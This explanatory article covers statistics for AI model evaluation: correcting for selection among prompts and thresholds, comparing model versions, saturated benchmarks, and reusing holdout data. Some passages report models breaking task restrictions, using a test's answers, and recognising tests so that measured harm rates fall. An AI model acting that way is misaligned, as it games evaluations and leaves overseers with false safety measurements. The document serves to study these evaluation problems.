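The number of attacks needed grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a prompt misses at most 5% of attacks, a developer with one candidate needs 59 attacks without a miss. With 20 candidates, the developer needs 117, and with 100, 149. These figures apply only if the prompts are fixed before anyone runs them on the certification data. Jawad and colleagues' second method writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results, so it needs extra protection against repeated use of the same data.

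### One band for every score cut-off

A developer who wants to consider every possible score cut-off can use a band that covers them all at once. The pass rate at a cut-off is the share of trials that score at or above it, so a graph of the pass rate at every cut-off describes the whole distribution of scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in a form that Pascal Massart sharpened in 1990, limits how far the observed graph can be from the true one:

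P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives a 95% band with ε = √(ln 40/(2n)). For 1,000 trials this is 4.3 percentage points. The developer can then choose any cut-off after seeing the results and report its pass rate as the observed rate ±4.3 points.

The margins of the different methods for 1,000 trials, using the normal approximation for all but the band, are:

| Method | Pass rate of 50% | Pass rate of 2% |
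|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | ±3.1 points | ±0.87 points |
| Bonferroni, 5 candidates | ±4.1 | ±1.14 |
| Bonferroni, 9 candidates | ±4.4 | ±1.23 |
| Bonferroni, 100 candidates | ±5.5 | ±1.54 |
| Half-and-half split, any number of candidates | ±4.4 | ±1.23 |
| Band for all score cut-offs | ±4.3 | ±4.3 |

The band is a poor choice for rare harms. It is slightly narrower than the margin from splitting at a pass rate of 50%. At 2% it is more than three times as wide, because it allows the same error at every pass rate, while the uncertainty in a pass rate shrinks as the rate approaches zero. With the band, a developer who observed a harm rate of 2% could say only that the true rate was below 6.3%.

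The normal approximation is rough at a pass rate of 2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1% for 20 passes in 1,000 trials and from 1.0% to 3.6% for 10 passes in 500, so splitting still widens the interval by about the same proportion.

The inequality also assumes that the scores come independently from one distribution, which is not strictly true of trials from items of different difficulty. For a claim about new items, the developer could meet this assumption by using one trial from each of the 100 items, but the band would widen to ±13.6 points.

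In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) tried another bound that holds for all settings at once and found its practical performance "quite poor". They expected this because the bound must also hold for settings that nobody would choose.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed Learn then Test to find settings that meet a tolerance without estimating the error rate of every setting precisely. It works as follows:

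1. Fix the tolerance and list the candidate settings.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true error rate is above the tolerance, and calculate a p-value: the largest chance, under that assumption, of a result at least as good as the one observed. For yes-or-no results this comes from the binomial distribution.
3. Apply a rule that keeps the chance of certifying any bad candidate below 5%, such as requiring each p-value to be below 5%/K.
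4. Choose any of the certified candidates, using the same data if convenient.

Step 3 can use a more powerful rule called fixed-sequence testing if the developer knows in advance which candidates are most likely to pass. The developer tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. No further correction is needed however long the list is, because the procedure can certify a bad candidate only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

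Suppose a developer wants a score cut-off for a judge model that misses at most 10% of harmful transcripts, and has 200 independent transcripts that people have labelled as harmful. A low cut-off misses few of them but raises more false alarms. The natural order is to start with the lowest useful cut-off, 2, and work upwards:

| Score cut-off | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts missed | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
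| p-value | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.7% | 21% |

The first four cut-offs pass and the fifth, 6, fails, so the developer stops and uses 5, the certified cut-off that raises the fewest false alarms. The observed miss rate at 6 is only 8%, but a judge with a true miss rate of 10% would do at least that well about a fifth of the time. A Bonferroni correction over nine cut-offs would require a p-value below 0.56% and certify nothing above 4.

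For the same tolerance, the methods differ in how many misses they allow:

| Method | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|
| One cut-off fixed in advance | 12 of 200 |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 12 of 200 |
| Bonferroni, 9 cut-offs | 9 of 200 |
| Half-and-half split | 4 of 100 |
| One-sided band for all cut-offs | 2 of 200 |

In this example, fixed-sequence testing is as good as choosing the cut-off in advance, and clearly better than splitting. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes the same approach for recommendations, where the method starts with a short list and lengthens it until the error rate might exceed the limit.

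The guarantee requires independent data from the population the claim is about, and an order chosen without looking at those data. If the error rate only rises or only falls as the threshold increases, the order can follow the threshold values, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. The result is still valid with a poor order, but one early failure will end the search before it reaches better candidates. To reduce this risk, Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide the 5% among them.

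The result also shows only that a setting meets the tolerance. Unlike an ordinary report, it does not provide an unbiased estimate of the setting's error rate. If the developer relaxes the tolerance after seeing which settings fail, the guarantee no longer holds.

### When splitting is still the better choice

The stronger reason to split is that some choices have alternatives nobody can list, and splitting does not require a list. When Anthropic's staff refined prompts by studying cases where Claude had failed, they could not have listed every prompt they might have written after seeing different failures. A team that reads transcripts and argues about what should count as harmful has the same problem. A long list of candidates is a weaker reason to split, because even for a million candidates at a pass rate of 50%, Bonferroni's margin is about 8.6 points, only roughly twice that of a half-and-half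 split.

Splitting is also better for reporting on a list of selected items. The developer could instead use all ten trials and correct for the selection by calculating a lower bound on the pass rate of each of the 100 items, with the 5% error rate divided among them. But an item that passed all ten trials would then have a lower bound of only 47%. Splitting also gives little information about a single item, but it measures the list as a whole well. In the earlier example where half of the items have a 90% pass rate, about 46 items make the list, and their 230 reporting trials give their average pass rate to within about 4 points.

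A developer can also combine the methods by using a small tuning part to narrow or order the candidates, then testing them on the rest. *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, a worked example from the open-source Python library MAPIE, does this for 100 thresholds of a simple classifier. The aim is to find thresholds with at least 80% precision (the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class) with 90% confidence. Precision can rise and fall as the threshold moves, so there is no natural order for testing the thresholds. The example uses 30% of the 500 calibration points to learn an order and the other 70% to run the tests.

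It compares this with three alternatives that use all 500 points. One simply takes the threshold with the lowest observed precision above 80%. The others are Bonferroni and Holm's method, a version of Bonferroni that relaxes the requirement a little after each success.

| Method | Precision, calibration data | Precision, test data |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| Bonferroni | 88.6% | 85.6% |
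| Holm | 87.6% | 85.5% |
| Learned order, then fixed-sequence testing | 85.1% | 81.5% |

The uncorrected threshold missed the 80% target on the test data, and the other three met it. Of those three, the learned order came closest to 80%, with a lower threshold that flags more cases. This was a single run on simulated data. Precision fell by 2 to 4 points under every method, so much of the uncorrected threshold's drop probably came from a lucky calibration sample rather than from the choice of threshold. The corrected methods met the target because they had left a margin for that kind of luck.

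## What happens when the same items test a later model version?

If a developer reserves five trials per item from version 1 and never looks at them, those trials still describe only version 1, so version 2 needs new trials. The only things a developer can save for a future version are items that nobody has used yet.

Any change that could affect the pass probabilities creates a new version here, including a new system prompt, a different set of tools or further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes testing several snapshots from different points in training. Each snapshot needs separate trials.

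If the developer chose a pass bar or a score cut-off using version 1's trials, that threshold is already fixed when version 2 is tested, so the developer can report all ten of version 2's trials per item without splitting them. The developer does need to split version 2's trials to choose something from version 2's own results, such as a list of the items it has mastered.

The old version's figures are misleading on a list of items chosen using those same figures. In the all-50% example, suppose the developer lists the items that version 1 passed at least 8 times in 10, then runs version 2, which is equally good, on that list. Version 1's pass rate is 82% and version 2's is about 50%, so version 2 appears 32 points worse. A list of items that version 1 failed at least 8 times in 10 would produce an equally false improvement, from 18% to 50%. To avoid both errors, the developer can choose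 the list using the tuning part of version 1's results and compare version 2 with the reporting part.

### Comparing two versions on the same items

When two model versions run on the same items, an easy set raises both scores, so much of the luck in which items were chosen cancels out of the difference between the scores. If the versions run on different sets, one set may be easier, and the difference will include that luck.

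Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the two versions' item variances and τ₁² and τ₂² their trial variances. Let c be the correlation between their true pass rates across items. With N items and R trials per item for each version, the variance of the difference between the overall pass rates is

[σ₁² + σ₂² − 2cσ₁σ₂ + (τ₁² + τ₂²)/R] / N

With different items, the term containing c disappears.

In the running example of 100 items with 10 trials each, suppose both versions have an item variance of 0.17 and a trial variance of 0.0585. These values give an intraclass correlation of 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems. If c is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 5.9 percentage points with different items to 2.8 with the same items. Matching that precision with different items would take about 440 items per version.

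The benefit depends heavily on how similar the versions are:

| Correlation between the versions' item pass rates | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 points |
| 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 |

These figures apply to the new-items claim. For the fixed-benchmark claim, differences between items do not count as error, so the standard error is 1.1 points whatever the correlation.

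A developer can use the method without knowing c. Subtracting one version's pass rate from the other's on each item gives 100 differences, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √100. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the standard error is again 2.8 points.

Pairing also makes repeated trials more useful. Extra trials do little for a single version's score on new items, but a paired comparison removes much of the error from the choice of items, so the noise in the trials matters more:

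| Trials per item | Standard error, different items | Standard error, same items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 5.8 | 2.6 |

Trial splitting therefore widens the interval a little more when both versions are tested on the same items. Comparing the versions on five reporting trials per item instead of ten widens it by 7%, compared with less than 2% when the items are different.

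### How much pairing helps on real benchmarks

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) tested this on more than 100,000 model pairs across many benchmarks. Wang calls the error from the choice of items "data noise" and the error from variation in a model's answers "prediction noise".

One example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each pass about half of them. Wang gives these approximate figures for typical pairs:

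| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Neither pairing nor averaging alone comes close to the effect of both together.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb that, with one trial per item, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N). The rule follows from a simple model in which both versions have the same pass probability u on each item, and u varies between items according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. The variance of one trial, u(1 − u), then averages p(1 − p)/2 across items, so the two versions' variances add up to p(1 − p). In the running example, where the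 variances imply an average pass rate of about 65% or 35%, the rule gives 4.8 points, close to the 4.3 in the table above.

When two versions are very closely related, the choice of items may add almost nothing to the error in comparing them. Wang used the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of that from variation in the answers. With one answer per problem, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

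All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so these results may not hold for tests of harmful behaviour. Safety training between versions could change how the model responds to some kinds of request, such as those about weapons, but not others. The versions' pass rates would then be less correlated, and pairing would help less. Wang also does not account for related items, such as those written from one template.

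Wang argues that people usually care about the ability behind a test rather than its particular questions, which would make most claims about a fixed benchmark of little use. Wang allows exceptions for goals such as memorising a published set of driving-test questions or solving specific open problems. A safety developer may have more exceptions, since a model's ability to complete one particular dangerous task can matter in itself.

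### When a threshold no longer suits the model

Chance variation in the new version's results can't influence a threshold carried over from an earlier version, but the new version may behave differently in ways that make that threshold unsuitable.

The right score cut-off depends on how a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give fuller refusals than Claude Sonnet 4, often adding background on the harms, laws and ethics involved. A grader whose cut-off suited short refusals might misjudge these. Suppose a cut-off misses 10% of version 1's harmful responses and 30% of version 2's, with no false alarms. If the true harm rate rises from 10% to 12%, the measured rate will fall from 9% to 8.4%. The developer can detect this error only by having people label some of the new version's transcripts.

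Prompts can also go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a set of small AI research tasks for which the company had set a threshold of 0.6. The new models scored 0.355 and 0.365, below the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suggested that the new models might have scored lower partly because its staff had optimised the prompts mainly for the older model. In a test of dangerous abilities, this kind of error is unsafe because it understates what the new model can do.

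The opposite happened in a test where models had to speed up a piece of code. Two variants restricted the permitted methods, and the setup repeatedly encouraged the model to consider whether it could do more. Anthropic found that this encouragement often led recent models to break the restrictions. The grader did not reject the results, so the scores came to reflect both skill and willingness to ignore instructions. Anthropic stopped treating the two variants as reliable and kept a third, which had no restrictions.

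Developers also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic runs trials in which biology experts write a protocol for reconstructing a virus with a model's help. It had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 as an important warning sign. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and consultation with experts, so a model would have to help more to trigger the warning. The change didn't affect the outcome, because the group using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds. A reader comparing versions also has to allow for differences in trial length, since participants had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.6.

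### Scores near the ceiling

As models improve, more items reach a pass rate of 100% and no longer show differences between versions. When the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49% of SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic said one of the benchmark's strengths was that no model had yet reached 50%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the same benchmark in April 2026.

Scores on tests of refusing harmful requests have been near the ceiling for longer. Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of clearly harmful requests for Claude Opus 4.1 and 99.29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of harmful responses fell by 43%, and Anthropic's test was large enough for this half-point difference to be statistically significant. With the running example's 1,000 trials, the models would give about 12 and 7 harmful responses on average. That difference of 5 has a standard error of more than 4, even for the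 fixed benchmark. Anthropic considers these tests close to saturated but still useful for noticing if a later model gets worse.

A ceiling creates a different problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Developers often use these as rule-out tests, in which a low score is evidence that a model lacks the ability but a high score doesn't prove the model has it. Once a model exceeds the bar, developers can't use the test to rule out the ability in later versions.

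Anthropic tested several models on a task that required writing a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was success in 20% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, which counted as below the threshold, although a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would have 4 or fewer successes about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 4 then succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and Anthropic no longer used the task to rule out the ability.

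### Leaked items and recognised tests

A later model version is more likely to have seen a benchmark's items, because it has usually trained on more recent text, which may include discussions of the benchmark and copies of its answers. When OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which came from public code.

Comparing the two versions on the same items does not cancel the effect of leakage, because leakage may raise the new version's pass rate without affecting the old one's. If 10 of 100 items leak between versions and the pass rate on each rises from 30% to 80%, the new version's overall pass rate rises 5 points even if it does no better on the other 90.

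A model can also find answers during the test. Two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials on the hard variant of a forecasting task beat the threshold, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test's correct answers in both. When Anthropic tests the model with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, it blocks addresses that match a list of patterns covering dataset hosts, homework sites, papers and individual forum posts. Such a list needs regular updating because people keep posting about the questions.

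Some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal states seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

A comparison between versions could be distorted if one recognises test items more often than the other. Suppose both versions would respond harmfully to 10% of the requests in ordinary use, but never do so when they recognise a test. If version 1 recognises 20% of the items and version 2 recognises 60%, their measured harm rates will be 8% and 4%. Version 2 will look twice as safe even though both are equally harmful in ordinary use. More trials will make the measured rates more precise but won't correct this error.

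### Anthropic's hard coding problems, 2025–2026

Anthropic's reported scores on the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified illustrate several of these difficulties. Anthropic reported a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then for seven more models within about a year, including the Claude Sonnet 4.5 score described earlier.

Anthropic used 42 of the 45 problems at first and all of them from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The last column below shows how each later model could have scored on the original 42, depending on whether it always or never passed the three added problems.

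| Model | Average problems passed | Pass rate | Possible pass rate on the original 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.65 of 42 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 41.4% to 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 42.9% to 50.0% |
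| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 43.4% to 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 44.5% to 51.7% |

The bar stayed at 50%, but the three extra problems may have affected the result. On the original 42, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1 or nearly 5 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have exceeded the bar. The earlier cards describe the 42 as the "valid" tasks, which suggests that Anthropic had found something wrong with the other three. If no model could pass those three, adding them raised the bar from 50% to 53.6% of the original problems. Publishing the pass count for each problem would show how each model scored on the original 42.

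The number of runs also varied. The stated rule was to average over 10 runs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 20 attempts. Anthropic reported an average of 21.24 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would have at most one decimal place if every problem had exactly 10 runs. The variation matters little for an average pass rate, but it would matter for splitting the pass counts.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported the snapshot that scored highest on each test. This is a cautious choice for judging danger, and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between these results and those of the released snapshot. But reporting the highest score makes the trend across model versions harder to read. If a developer tests four equally good snapshots, the best score will on average be about one standard error too high. On this benchmark, one standard error is between 1.2 and 2.4 points, depending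 on how much the problems differ in difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1 point. A developer who wanted an unbiased score for the best snapshot could choose it using tuning trials and report its score on the other trials.

Only the large early gains are clear, such as the 16.5 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Among the later ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.9 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 10 runs per problem and the same intraclass correlation and correlation between versions as in the running example, the standard error of that difference is about 1.7 points for the 45 problems and 4.4 for similar problems in general.

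Scores may also have been approaching a ceiling well below 100%. OpenAI's 2026 audit found faults in many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. If a third of the 45 problems were impossible, a model would have to pass 75% of the rest to reach the bar. Leakage would instead raise scores, and the published averages are not enough to separate the two effects.

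When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, crossing the bar would have changed little because the company had already met the requirements that applied at that level, including stronger security. It still had to decide whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The model had exceeded the limits on most of the automated tests for that ability, and Anthropic said it would probably discontinue those tests.

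Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It concluded that each either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16. Those reasons may be sound, but following up with only these five could only lower the count. Anthropic had set limits in advance for its survey on Claude Opus 4.5 but set none for this one.

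Other evidence then replaced the old test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The tasks also became longer. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary on that card, the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's published summary reports its conclusion as a risk category that applies to the model, "autonomy threat model 1".

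### Withholding, rotating and retiring items

Anthropic could not swap in fresh problems of the same kind because none had been held in reserve. OpenAI had included as many of the problems rated at over an hour as it could when it built SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark's maintainer has to plan for a reserve from the start.

Keepers can withhold items to different degrees. NIST's testing programme withholds its datasets from developers. In early 2025, Anthropic described a virology knowledge test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as not yet public but available to the major AI companies through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing items this way limits leakage onto the internet, but the companies can still tune their prompts and thresholds to the items. When a keeper runs even a fully hidden item on a company's servers, the company receives the prompt, so the item is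 no longer fully secret.

Holding items back makes the paired comparison less precise. If a developer keeps half of the 100 items for later, the standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.0 points.

Rotation replaces the items gradually over several versions. Suppose a developer has 200 items, uses 100 at a time and replaces the oldest 25 for each new version. The supply lasts for five versions. Successive versions share 75 items, so comparing them has a standard error of 3.3 points. The first and fifth versions share none, so comparing them directly has a standard error of 5.9 points. Adding up the four changes between successive versions reduces this to 4.6 if every pair of versions has a correlation of 0.8.

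A keeper should choose which items to retire without using the results that will appear in the report. In the all-50% example, retiring the items that a version passed at least 8 times in 10, and then reporting the same trials on the remaining items, would lower the version's reported pass rate to about 48%. Retiring items by age or choosing them using the tuning part avoids this.

### Linking an old set to a new one

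When the items change, the easiest way to keep versions comparable is to run the old version on the new set. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.99% for Claude Sonnet 4 on refusal tests that covered several languages. In September it ran a revised test in English only, on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99.29%. The rate of harmful responses fell by 60% on the September test, but comparing Claude Sonnet 4.5's score with the May figure would have shown a fall of only 30%.

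If the old version is no longer available, the keeper can link the sets through anchor items, which appear in both. Suppose a developer keeps 40 of the 100 items as anchors and replaces the other 60. The results are:

| | Anchor items | Whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, old set | 60% | 65% |
| Version 2, new set | 68% | 70% |

Version 2's overall score is 5 points higher, but part of that difference reflects the change of items. On the anchors, the gain is 8 points. If version 2 had gained as much on the 60 retired items, it would have scored 73% on the old set. The anchor comparison has a larger standard error, 4.5 points instead of 2.8, because it uses only 40 items.

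A gain of 8 points on the anchors cannot apply to every item, since an item that version 1 passed 95% of the time can gain only 5 points. Test designers often deal with this by working in odds. The odds for the anchors' average rose 42%, from 1.5:1 to 2.125:1. The same proportional increase would take a 95% item to about 96.4%. Item response theory, a statistical framework used in many school examinations, applies this idea to individual items by estimating each one's difficulty along with each model's ability. However, it needs reliable data on every item, and Wang notes that earlier researchers found it worked poorly on language-model benchmarks. Wang argues that results on small numbers of questions are unreliable because models' answers vary, a problem that repeated trials would help to correct.

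The choice of anchors also matters. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a 2026 survey by Ling, Lin and colleagues of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, describes methods that use past models' results to pick a small representative set of items, which some researchers also call anchors. These methods estimate a full benchmark score with less testing, but like linking, they depend on old patterns holding for new models. Ling and colleagues report that their advantage over random selection may shrink when models change a lot. A random sample of the old items, balanced by topic, is therefore a reasonable choice for linking too.

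Anchors have also been exposed the longest. If 4 of the 40 anchors leak and their pass rates rise from 30% to 80%, they add 5 points to the apparent gain. The developer can use the tuning trials to find and drop anchors that improved far more than the rest, then use the reporting trials to measure the gain on those that remain. Real progress on a particular kind of task would produce the same pattern, so the developer should read the transcripts before deciding that an anchor has leaked.

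## How many times can the reporting part be consulted?

A developer who chooses a threshold on the tuning part can consult the reporting part once and get an unbiased estimate. If that estimate influences the developer's next choice, the choice is no longer independent of the reporting part, and a second estimate from the same results can be too favourable. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

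A developer can overfit to the reporting part even when it is kept secret, because every answer reveals something about the hidden results. In the earlier example, people labelled 100 reporting trials as passes or failures. Suppose an evaluator keeps those labels secret and tells the developer only how often a judge model agrees with them. The developer submits 40 judges that mark every transcript at random. By luck, about 18 of them agree with more than half of the labels, and the average agreement among those 18 is 54%. If the developer then builds a judge that follows their majority vote, it will agree with about 64% of the secret labels but only 50% of new ones.

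With 400 worthless judges, the majority vote would reach about 88%, compared with about 65% for the best single judge. A Bonferroni correction for the 400 judges would cover the best one but not the majority vote, because the developer needed the scores to build it. Blum and Hardt (2015) devised this attack in *The Ladder* to test machine-learning competition leaderboards.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables and a random label unrelated to them. The simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although its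 true accuracy was 50%. The holdout result was too high because the analyst had already used that set to select variables, even though only to confirm findings from the training set.

### New trials on the same items

Running new trials for each model version restores some of the lost independence, and all of it for a fixed-benchmark claim. Even if a developer designed version 2 after studying every result from version 1, the new trials measure version 2's true pass rate on these 100 items without bias. The developer still has to correct for the number of tests, but an ordinary Bonferroni correction is enough, however the developer chose the versions. If each test compares a new version with an old one, the old version needs new trials too.

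New trials are not enough to support a claim about new items, because the trials still use the same items. When a developer sees that one change raised the score and another didn't, the developer learns partly what works in general and partly what suits these items, and the next version builds on both. The earlier example with ten prompts showed one round of this, and further rounds can add to the error.

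Trial splitting gives no protection here because both parts contain the same items. To make new-items claims about a series of versions, the developer needs separate reporting items, like group B in the earlier design. The remedies below assume the developer has them.

### A tree of possible tests

Suppose an evaluator holds the reporting items and tells the developer only whether each version is approved. The developer may build one second version after an approval and a different one after a denial, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe this as a branching tree. Over T versions, it contains

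1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T − 1) = 2^T − 1

possible tests. The developer follows one path through the tree and sees only T of them.

For any given series of verdicts, the developer's way of working determines the next version without further information from the reporting items, so an ordinary test of that version is valid. The possible series of verdicts form a tree, and nobody knows in advance which path the developer will follow. But if the chance of an error anywhere in the tree is at most 5%, so is the chance of an error on the path taken. A Bonferroni correction for the whole tree therefore covers adaptive reuse.

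Ten versions give 1,023 possible tests. For an overall error rate of 5%, each test can have an error rate of only about 0.005%, compared with 0.5% if the developer had fixed all ten versions in advance.

The effect on the gain that a version must show is much smaller than that hundredfold difference suggests. Suppose all 100 items are reporting items and the difference between two versions has a standard error of 2.8 points, as in the earlier example. Under the normal approximation, which is rough at such small error rates, a new version must beat the approved one by these margins:

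| Answers over ten versions | Possible tests | Error rate per test | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None until all ten are built | 10 | 0.5% | 7.3 points |
| Verdicts, stopping at the first approval | 10 | 0.5% | 7.3 |
| Verdicts, stopping at the second approval | 55 | 0.09% | 8.8 |
| Verdicts, no early stop | 1,023 | 0.005% | 11.0 |
| Exact pass rates | about 10²⁷ | almost zero | 31 |

A developer who stops at the first approval needs no extra correction, because every earlier verdict was a denial and only one history is possible at each step. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in SparseValidate, which limits how many times one of the two answers can occur. This keeps the tree of possible histories small even if the developer asks many questions.

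Publishing exact pass rates makes the tree very large, because 1,000 trials can produce 1,001 different rates, and each could lead to a different next version. Rounding the published rates reduces the number of branches.

Reuse with verdicts still requires fewer items than a new set for every version. To detect the same gain as with ten versions fixed in advance, reuse would take about 2.3 times as many items, while new sets would take ten times as many.

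### Noisy answers

A developer often needs a number as well as a verdict. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains how adding random noise to the number can make it safer to report. The paper uses differential privacy, a method for protecting personal records that adds enough noise that replacing any one record hardly changes the probability of any answer. On a benchmark, this stops the developer from learning much about particular items and fitting the model to them.

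If the evaluator gives exact averages, the test set may have to grow in proportion to the number of adaptive questions. If the evaluator adds noise to each answer, the test set needs to grow only with roughly the square root of that number. For questions fixed in advance, it needs to grow only with the logarithm of their number.

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, saves more by answering in full only when the developer's own figure is wrong. On a benchmark, it would work like this:

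1. The evaluator sets a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of failed checks.
2. The developer asks for a rate, such as a version's pass rate. The evaluator calculates it on both the tuning items and the reporting items.
3. If the two figures differ by less than the tolerance plus some random noise, the evaluator returns the tuning figure. The developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
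4. If they differ by more, the evaluator returns the reporting figure with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the variables were informative, the analyst could still use Thresholdout to find a good classifier.

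The formal guarantee requires far more items than an ordinary benchmark has. Answering ten questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence would take about 4 million independent items under the theorem's constants, even with a budget of one failed check. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their simulation than the proof requires and say they did not intend the proof's values to be used directly.

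The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has studied the same problem because makers of medical software want to reuse scarce test data when they update a product. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an experiment in which several algorithms were repeatedly retrained and tested on one fairly small dataset. Reusing the data without Thresholdout substantially inflated their scores. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the reported scores less certain.

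For a claim about new items, Thresholdout also needs different items in the two parts. With trial splitting, the two figures would nearly always agree, so the check would find nothing wrong.

### Announcing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and adds no noise. It reports the best score so far instead of a score for every submission:

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as 5 points, and publishes the first score rounded to the nearest step.
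2. If a later submission beats the published best by more than one step, the evaluator publishes its rounded score.
3. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best score.

With steps of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 100%. Most answers repeat the previous one, so the tree has far fewer branches. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples. If every submission instead gets an almost exact score, an attacker can create an error that grows with √(k/n).

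In the example with 400 worthless judges, the developer would see at most about seven new records, instead of the scores of all the judges that beat 50%. A majority vote of seven judges gains much less from luck.

Choosing the step size in advance can be difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that sets it automatically. It reports a new score if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, which would be 2.8 points in the running example. A version that is no better than the current best would exceed this about 16% of the time, so the rule is a rough filter and doesn't prove that each reported improvement is real.

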